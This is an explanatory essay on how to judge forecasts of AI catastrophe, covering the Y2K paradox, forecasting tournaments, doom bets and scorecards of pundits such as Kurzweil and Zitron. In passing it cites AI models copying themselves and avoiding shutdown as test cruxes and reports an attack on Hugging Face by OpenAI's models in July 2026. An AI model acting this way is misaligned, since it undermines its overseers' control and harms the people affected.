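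A quiet outcome can't by itself settle whether a danger was real, but some quiet outcomes are more informative than others. Suppose an observer thinks the danger was as likely to be real as not. If it was real, a place that made thorough repairs had a 95% chance of avoiding serious trouble, while a place that did nothing had only a 20% chance. If it wasn't real, no place would have had serious trouble.

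| Where nothing serious happened | Chance of that if the danger was real | Observer's confidence that it was real |
|---|---|---|
| A place that made thorough repairs | 95% | 49% |
| A place that did nothing | 20% | 17% |
| A place that did nothing, with an even chance that others' repairs protected it | 58% | 37% |

Calm in New York should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Calm in Rome should have, but less than the critics thought.

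There are other ways to tell prevention from a false alarm. Before 2000, engineers often set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system. Some of the copies failed, so the fault was real. Most of the faults that repair teams missed took hours or days to fix and did little damage, which suggests that the average unrepaired fault was a nuisance. So the repairs to old banking, tax and payroll systems were probably worth the money, but much of the spending on small offices and on the chips inside ordinary equipment probably wasn't.

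Before 2000, engineers could test for Y2K failures by setting a computer's clock forward. AI has a fairly close equivalent, because researchers can switch off a model's safeguards in a closed environment and see what it does. Comparing countries would be harder. If every government slowed AI development and no catastrophe followed, there would be no counterpart to Italy, which did little to prepare for Y2K, to compare them with.

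Whether the paradox can excuse a warning also depends on its wording. De Jager said that computers would fail if nobody repaired them. By early 1999 he was saying publicly that the repairs had succeeded and the worst would not happen, so the quiet New Year was what he expected. The Yourdons had told people to prepare for the repairs to fall short, so they can't defend their warning by pointing out that the repairs succeeded.

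The public mostly ignored this distinction. Before 2000, De Jager was so well known that the American Stock Exchange named an index of Y2K repair companies after him. Afterward, people accused him of promoting a hoax, though he kept working as a speaker on how organizations handle change. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, checked his university's systems and announced in December 1999 that he expected few serious problems. He was right, but he later recalled that hardly any journalists were interested.

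### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Skeptics far more eminent than Anderson have been wrong. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on September 11, 1933, that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The speech annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who read about it in the Times. Within weeks, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. Scientists ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

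Rutherford was right about the methods he was discussing. Physicists of the time fired charged particles at atoms, and so few of them hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to speak as if no one would find a better method. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before, and neutrons worked better because they have no charge for the nucleus to repel. A skeptic who correctly lists the weaknesses of today's AI systems can make the same mistake by assuming that later systems will share them.

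Rutherford's "moonshine" remark did him no harm. He already had a Nobel Prize and a peerage, and he died in October 1937, more than a year before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split. His ashes are in Westminster Abbey, near Isaac Newton's grave, and element 104 has been called rutherfordium since 1997. Writers on technology still quote the remark as a warning against overconfident experts, but they don't think of him as a bad physicist.

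Rutherford may not have believed his own public dismissal of atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford had privately advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defense official, to keep an eye on it because it might one day matter for the country's security. If so, Rutherford's public estimate was lower than his private one, and Jacob Coxon says the same of senior people at AI companies. Jenkin's evidence is indirect, though, and Rutherford could have thought atomic energy very unlikely but still worth watching.

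### Separate reputations and missing cases

Ehrlich and Simon each had one reputation among their colleagues and another among the public, and the two hardly affected each other. AI researchers' reputations will probably divide in a similar way. If decades pass safely, researchers who gave high estimates are likely to keep the respect of colleagues who used their technical work and shared their worry, while the public remembers whoever named the boldest figure or the nearest date. Researchers who gave low estimates could likewise keep their colleagues' respect after a disaster that people survive.

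Outsiders also seem to remember an object or a phrase better than an argument. The check for $576.07 is more famous than anything Simon wrote about population, although the bet tested little of what he wrote. People on either side of the AI debate therefore have reason to be careful about which bets they accept, because a bet on a bad measure can discredit a good argument for decades or lend credibility to a bad one.

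Ehrlich, Rutherford and the *Limits to Growth* team all did well, but their cases are weak evidence that experts rarely suffer for being wrong. People know these cases because those involved were eminent, and eminent people have the most protection. Suppose 100 people make the same failed prediction, and the ten who are eminent keep their careers while the other 90 lose theirs. If historians write about five of the eminent people and one of the others, 83% of the careers on record will have survived, compared with 10% of all 100.

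In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!*, which made much the same forecast as Ehrlich and put the year in the title. Ehrlich endorsed their proposal to stop sending food to countries they considered hopeless, including India. Ehrlich became a celebrity, but few people now remember the Paddocks. Their obscurity could be a penalty for getting the date wrong, or they may have been less entertaining on television.

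Allan Mazur collected health warnings before checking which were right, so the outcomes did not affect which warnings he studied. Nobody seems to have done the same for the famine forecasters of the 1960s. For AI, lists of people already exist, such as the participants in the forecasting tournament and the 1,171 people who signed the July 2026 letter. Someone could look up all of them in 2036, including those who have left the field.

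## Whether a record on other questions can stand in for a score

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100, but the people who make such forecasts also predict things that become known within a year or two, such as test results and company revenues. An audience can use their accuracy on those questions as a proxy record to judge the forecast that hasn't resolved. Jensen Huang used one when he cited Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, though he picked a single miss. A forecasting tournament is fairer because everyone gets the same questions and nobody can advertise only their correct predictions.

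Forecasting tournaments have worked well for questions about world affairs. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran one with hundreds of questions, and a small group of participants, now called superforecasters, kept beating the rest. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the winning program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (lower is better) than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. A review of AI forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), recommends similar tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, but calls extending these methods to distant questions an open problem.

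### What has to carry over

A forecaster's record on other questions can stand in for a score only if the same skill works on catastrophes, which is doubtful. IARPA's forecasting questions concerned events that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Philip Tetlock, who founded the research on superforecasters, and his co-authors see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of superforecasting to fall toward zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

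A record on rare events is also hard to build. Suppose a tournament asks 100 independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time gets a perfect score and beats one who correctly said 1%. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 passage in which Nassim Taleb and Tetlock wrote that no one had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that no one would live long enough to finish it.

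For a record on short-run questions to stand in for a score on long-run ones, both kinds of question must also depend on the same things. To predict AI systems' test scores next year, a forecaster mainly needs to know how fast AI is improving. To predict a catastrophe, the forecaster also needs to know what goals powerful systems will have and whether people could stop them.

The record also has to cover enough questions. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 50% on each of 100 questions, and another is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster still gets the better total about one time in seven. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) likewise found in simulations that 100 questions are too few to separate skill from luck reliably. Superforecasters did, however, stay accurate from one year to the next.

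### The first 38 answers

The main test of proxy records for AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' much lower figure for extinction by AI. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The organizers published the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

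Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
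| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four surprises had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. If an observer who had been evenly split between the experts and the superforecasters treats them as a single surprise with the average probabilities, the observer's confidence in the experts should rise to only about 72%. If the surprises had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', and that confidence should have risen to more than 98%.

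Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts had also expected faster change in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The choice of questions therefore strongly affects which group looks better.

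Individual forecasters from both groups also did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The "no change" algorithm has a better record than the typical participant, but it would put the probability of human extinction at zero, which few people would find reassuring.

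The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

This doesn't rule out a link. With 169 people, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. If real skill had a correlation of 0.2 with low estimates, and the 38-question score had a correlation of 0.5 with real skill, the tournament would show a correlation of only 0.1. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

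Other forecasting records may support higher estimates. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* listed some of the best performers in recent forecasting contests, including the group Samotsvety and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and noted that they put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The sample is tiny, and the commenter admitted that its members may influence one another. But an audience that wants to defer to "the best forecasters" can evidently get a high or low estimate, depending on which contest it consults.

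*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. It suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs once the risk of embarrassing feedback is far enough away, though superforecasters' low long-run estimates were equally safe from feedback. Another explanation is that someone who expects the danger to come decades from now should agree with everyone else about 2024 and disagree about 2100. One participant, who put extinction by AI at 22%, suspected that others had shaded their estimates because they took the 10% figure in the background material as the doomer position and didn't want to look even crazier by exceeding it.

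### Whether the low estimates lost weight

Superforecasters lost some standing in the press. Gizmodo wrote that AI is tricky to forecast "even for so-called superforecasters". Specialists still measure accuracy against them. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites as a credential that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy. The models' credential is therefore also a record on other questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

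Superforecasters have also changed their minds about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did over the nine months to spring 2026. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was then 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

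In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts, superforecasters and the public all gave roughly a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, Live Science reported. Some forecasters gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so their forecasts may reflect how they read the question more than what they thought AI could do.

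Expecting AGI by about 2050 doesn't commit forecasters to a high estimate of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on the same panel see only a 0.3% risk of such a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. A panel can have been wrong about capabilities and right about danger, because an estimate of catastrophe combines at least two judgments:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

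Suppose one forecaster gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 1% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 0.3%. Another gives 90% and 20%, for an overall risk of 18%. If powerful AI then arrives by 2040, the first forecaster was clearly worse at predicting its arrival. But once both account for this, their estimates of catastrophe are 1% and 20%. Most of their disagreement remains, and the arrival gives no evidence about which estimate is right.

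A bad record on AI capabilities should still count for something if a person's judgments of capabilities and danger come from the same habit. Someone who underestimated AI because they assume the world changes slowly may have underestimated the danger for the same reason. Equally, people with high estimates of the danger could owe a good record to a habit of expecting dramatic change. The research group Epoch AI analyzed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five AI benchmarks and fairly close on two others. They were much too low on AI companies' revenue ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual) and too high on how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem (2%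 forecast, about 0.6% actual). This record is respectable, but it mostly concerns capabilities rather than danger.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023, the same institute asked 22 people to find short-term questions that would bear on the danger of AI catastrophe itself. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

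The skeptics and the concerned group hardly converged on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had received since GPT-4, not to the skeptics' arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

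The participants looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer would narrow that gap by about 1.2 points on average.

The gap closes so little partly because different news would change each side's estimate. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers learn to align AI, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of a fairly informative question. A concerned participant at 25% has a one-in-five chance of hearing news that lowers the estimate to about 6%, and otherwise rises to about 30%. A skeptic at 1% has a one-in-five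 chance of rising to 3.4%, and otherwise drops to 0.4%. Their estimates would come close only if both got surprising news, about different things.

Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. If catastrophe requires such AI, certainty that it will arrive would raise the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%. This suggests that superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks should have done little to discredit their low estimates.

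They should have mattered, though, because the groups disagreed widely about what happens after AI reaches that level. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Someone whose forecasts have all been too slow so far has reason to reconsider a gap of centuries. The skeptics also said that they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was roughly such a demonstration, so asking the same 22 people again would show whether the skeptics respond as they predicted.

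Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the question was informative mostly because a trusted peer's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence, but they acknowledge that people may also defer to their friends.

### Grading people on other people's answers

Some researchers have tried to produce a score without waiting for an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which an organizer divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closest predictions earn the most. The organizer can pay out within days, even for a question about 2100.

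The forecasters are supposed to aim for the truth because it is the best answer to coordinate on. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They could settle on any of these answers, because nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too to match her.

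In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast the answers to ten questions, on topics such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, that would be settled at the end of the month. On the main measure, those who competed to match a panel of superforecasters were as accurate as those who competed to match the actual outcomes. Both groups did better than an ungraded group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, grading against outcomes worked slightly better.

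However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on actual outcomes, so the answer that others were trying to guess was still tied to what happened. Forecasts of extinction can't be tied to outcomes in this way. A forecaster who believes 20% and expects the other team's median to be 3% does best by saying 3%, and so does one who believes 0.01%. A prize for matching the median therefore adds to the pressure an ordinary audience already puts on forecasters to give the expected answer.

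Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records won't expect one another to be biased, and that large teams will find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large team helps with finding facts, but all 50 people can read the same article and wrongly reject its argument. In their 2022 proposal to use the method for existential risks, Karger and colleagues concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

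In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This would support the low estimates if predicting people took the same skill as predicting AI. A simpler explanation is that people assume others think somewhat as they do, so those near the typical view guess it best. If the participants had shared Daniel Kokotajlo's 70% estimate, the same test would probably have favored high estimates.

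### Betting on the end of the world

A bet on extinction seems impossible to collect, but the two sides can get around this by having the optimist pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all his public bets, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan (2017) published the terms, with the 2030 payment adjusted for inflation:

| | January 2017 | January 2030, if people are alive | January 2030, if AI has ended the world |
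|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Pays $100 | Receives $200 | Nothing |
| Yudkowsky | Receives $100 | Pays $200 | Nothing |

If money earned no interest, Yudkowsky would expect to gain only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 50%. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, and the threshold falls to about 35%. At 5.5%, the threshold falls to roughly zero, because $100 would double over the same period. Caplan therefore described his side as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

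The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2%, an ordinary loan would have been better for him at any probability of doom, because he would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200. Taking the bet shows a belief in doom only if the bettor is doing it for the money and can't get a cheaper loan.

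Yudkowsky said his bet with Caplan on the survival of the world did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive. People who cite the bet as Yudkowsky's forecast for 2030 are reading too much into it.

In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, paying $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. Those terms imply a real interest rate of more than 19%. Even someone who could not otherwise borrow at 2% would need to put doom at about 46% to break even, so this bet is better evidence of a high estimate. Colbourn has also accepted €10,000 in a bet that runs to the end of 2027. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes him as expecting AGI within five years, with about a 90% chance of doom if it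 comes. The other bettor puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) argues that anyone who took doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy the final years, and says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be doing so. The argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of an early date. Someone who puts the chance of doom within 13 years at 90% should be willing to pay a real interest rate of about 19% to borrow money now. But at 10%, the chance of never having to repay is worth only about 0.8 percentage points of extra interest a year, which would hardly change how anyone borrows. Lenders also limit what people can borrow, and a person trying to prevent the catastrophe has reasons not to go bankrupt if it doesn't come.

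Paying first solves the problem of collecting the money, but it doesn't let both sides gain reputation from winning. Caplan can add a win to his record, but if Yudkowsky or Colbourn wins, nobody will be left to give him credit. The terms also count any outcome with people still on the Earth's surface as a win for Caplan, so a disaster that killed most of humanity but left some survivors there would improve his betting record.

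Bets on AI's other effects avoid this problem because both sides expect to be around to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Ignoring interest, the odds favor MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20% and Moll's if it is below, so the stakes are some evidence of what each side believes. But growth is an imperfect measure of the larger disagreement, as were the metals that Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich chose for their bet. In the 2023 collaboration, neither side's view depended heavily on near-term economic effects, so neither result of the bet would do much to reassure the concerned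 group or alarm the skeptics.

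## Public scorecards of commentators' predictions

Tournaments and bets produce records only for people who take part, and most commentators never do. Checking their predictions requires going back through their columns, interviews and posts. A scorecard is a public list of the predictions found this way, with a verdict on each.

### How a scorecard is made

The grader collects statements, discards the untestable ones, decides what probability each remaining statement implied, finds out what happened, and publishes the verdicts. The grader's existing opinion of the speaker can affect every step.

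The choice of people can bias a scorecard. The Nation's *Pundit Accountability Project* describes a collection of video clips that began with 23 pundits, "typically the ones who have been most consistently wrong". A sample chosen that way can't show how often pundits in general are wrong.

Shortening a prediction can change whether it is judged correct. A Reddit user's list of Ed Zitron's failed predictions included one that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. But as Luu points out, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left the prediction out of a separate scorecard of Zitron because a company that spends more than it earns nearly always does one or the other. That is a sensible reason, but the omission also removed a correct prediction from the count.

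Commentators rarely give numbers, so the grader has to decide whether "I expect" means 60% or 95%. Someone also has to judge whether the prediction came true, and people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. A reader commenting on *Kurzweil's predictions* suggested hiding the speaker's name and showing some graders the original statement and others its opposite. If 60% of the first group agree that a technology is now everywhere, and 55% of the second agree that it isn't, some graders are agreeing with whichever statement they saw.

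Publication adds another filter, since a scorecard that finds a famous person to be about average will attract few readers.

### Tetlock's experts

The study behind most later scorecards avoided some of these problems by asking experts for numbers in advance. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over almost 20 years. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

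Tetlock graded the answers in two ways. Calibration measures whether events that an expert considers 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. Someone who gives every outcome the same probability can be well calibrated without showing which outcomes are more likely.

The experts barely beat an imaginary chimpanzee that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They easily beat Berkeley undergraduates but lost to a simple rule of predicting that the recent past would continue, and lost badly to statistical models. Bryan Caplan objected that the questions made the chimpanzee look better because they were hard and had only a few sensible answers. The experts weren't asked easy questions, such as whether an economy would grow by a million percent, which they would have gotten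 right. Caplan's objection weakens the comparison with the chimpanzee, but not the one with the simple rule.

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events experts were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time. Experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues working "far from the limelight", according to a passage quoted in Menand's *Everybody’s an Expert*. Producers may prefer confident guests, so this doesn't prove that attention worsens experts' judgment. Tetlock also told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should be "strident".

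Style of thinking best separated good forecasters from bad ones. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many small ones and doubt them all. Foxes did better on both measures and learned more from surprises. Tetlock calculated that foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If a surprise should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 50% and a typical hedgehog to about 70%.

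Experts who had been wrong often said they had been almost right, right but early, or unlucky. They hardly ever accepted the same excuses from rivals. Others said they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of caution. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

Another defense was that the questions covered too short a period, and that the experts would turn out to be right in the long run. But, as Collins notes, the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so at most a few of them could be right about where history was going.

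### Pundits against a coin

In 2011 five Hamilton College students graded predictions by public figures who hadn't volunteered to be assessed. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, sampled newspaper columns and Sunday talk shows from September 2007 to December 2008 and found 472 testable predictions by 26 columnists, politicians and officials. Two students read each person's statements separately and then agreed on a list of predictions.

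The students compiled a dictionary that rated wording from 1 (won't happen) to 5 (will happen), with 3 for a hedge. They gave a point for leaning the right way, took one off for leaning the wrong way, and gave nothing for a hedge:

score = 10 × (right − wrong) / total

Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* reports that nine of the 26 commentators did better than a coin flip and two did worse. The economist Paul Krugman had the top score, 8.2, with 15 predictions right, one wrong and one hedged. The columnist Cal Thomas came last.

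A coin flip is a poor standard, though, because many of the predictions were easy. Maureen Dowd of the New York Times got credit for predicting that a huge number of American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time. The period also ended with a sweeping Democratic victory, which helped Democrats who had predicted their own side would win. The college says liberals still did better when the students excluded political predictions, but that left only a handful of predictions per person.

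The statistics were also too lenient. Donaldson and colleagues calculated the chance that a coin would get exactly as many right as the pundit did, but the usual test is the chance of getting at least that many. For 11 right out of 15, the chance of exactly 11 is 4.2%, which is below the usual 5% limit, while the chance of at least 11 is 5.9%, which is above it. By this method, someone who got exactly 500 out of 1,000 right would seem to differ from a coin, because a coin lands on exactly 500 heads only 2.5% of the time.

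Several websites have tried to grade commentators' predictions permanently. Idle Words' *Wrong Tomorrow* (2009) announced a tracker meant to discourage the media from reporting expert predictions as news, and mentioned that an earlier site, Punditwatch, had "died a quiet death". PunditTracker followed a few years later, and its co-founder Sanjay Ayer explained the idea on public radio in KUOW's *Grading The Predictions Of Pundits*. Nobody seems to have reported what became of it. Such sites have to keep grading for years after the launch publicity has faded, and the people they grade have no reason to help.

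### Kurzweil's 86%, or 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been predicting rapid advances in computing and AI since 1990, and people who trust his forecasts often cite his record. The record depends heavily on who is grading it:

| Grader | Predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| An earlier review, summarized in 2020 | Predictions for 2009 | About half |
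| Luu | A Wikipedia list | 7% |

Kurzweil's figure includes 115 predictions he counted as correct and another 12 he counted as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%.

In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu graded the list of predictions cited in an article that repeated the 86% claim. The list may not match Kurzweil's own 147, so the two figures may partly describe different predictions. Luu also held Kurzweil to the wording and the date, a standard that can lower a score substantially. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge about 50% for his predictions as written, but would have given him between 78% and 89% for being broadly right.

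Even neutral graders disagree about whether predictions came true. Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), the volunteers agreed with one another only moderately. A percentage that graders do agree on can also be hard to interpret. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed the predictions of well-known science fiction writers, says on Cold Takes that there is no clear numerical line between a fine record and a bad one.

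Strictness alone still does not easily explain a gap as wide as 86% to 7%. Some of Kurzweil's predictions were also clearly wrong. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. He had pushed it back 18 years when only 15 had passed, so "right but early" is a poor excuse.

Luu took the futurists from a list compiled by Wikipedia editors, which avoids picking people for their mistakes. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the consultant Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague to grade. Luu says that futurists become renowned by making hundreds of predictions and mentioning only those that came true. Someone with 500 predictions and a 4% success rate has 20 impressive hits to talk about.

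### Grading the AI forecasters

Luu graded Zitron in 2026 partly because Zitron was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across. To avoid picking only the worst predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list, then removed those that were untestable or almost certain to come true. Luu judged the remaining predictions, and the reasoning behind them, to be generally wrong. In November 2024 Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. He also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its AI model Gemini was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million.

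Removing the near-certain predictions was a judgment call, but leaving them in would have been worse, because no scoring formula can make up for a badly chosen list. A commentator who makes ten predictions with complete confidence and gets them all wrong has an average Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If the commentator also makes 990 trivial predictions with complete confidence and they all come true, the average falls to 0.01, which looks excellent.

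*State of AI Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for partial ones. The treatment of partial hits matters more for the 2025 forecasts, which produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Their success rate is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial hit counts as a miss, half a hit or a full hit. The graders are judging their own work, but they publish a reason for every verdict and don't change the forecasts' original wording.

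They are also strict about dates. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war, and a year later they marked the prediction as a miss. It could fairly be called right but early, because by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls.

Other scorecards deal with *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 and AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) called that revenue prediction his clearest miss in March, with three months left, when the most generous estimate was $60 billion. AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks 56 predictions by Aschenbrenner, Ajeya Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman, marked the same prediction as confirmed. It counted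 the combined cloud-computing revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, more than $270 billion, although companies also rent cloud computers for many purposes besides AI.

The index calculates its hit rate only from predictions it has marked right or wrong, which will make forecasters look too good at first. Suppose someone makes 100 predictions at the start of 2025 for the end of 2028, and 50 of them come true, spread evenly over the four years. By the end of 2026, 25 have come true and none has failed, because the deadline is two years away. The hit rate at that point is 100%, but it will fall to 50% when the deadline passes and the other 50 are marked wrong.

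The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has the opposite bias. Its entries go back to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and include two early predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its *Methodology & scope* requires a forecast to name a year or a short period, and to have failed or still be open. This excludes correct forecasts and skeptics who said "never" without giving a date, so the archive can't show how often predictions about AI are wrong.

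Some of the archive's verdicts are also debatable. It counts Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast as a failure because the number of American radiologists has grown. But Hinton had said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and the number of radiologists doesn't show whether software reads scans better than they do.

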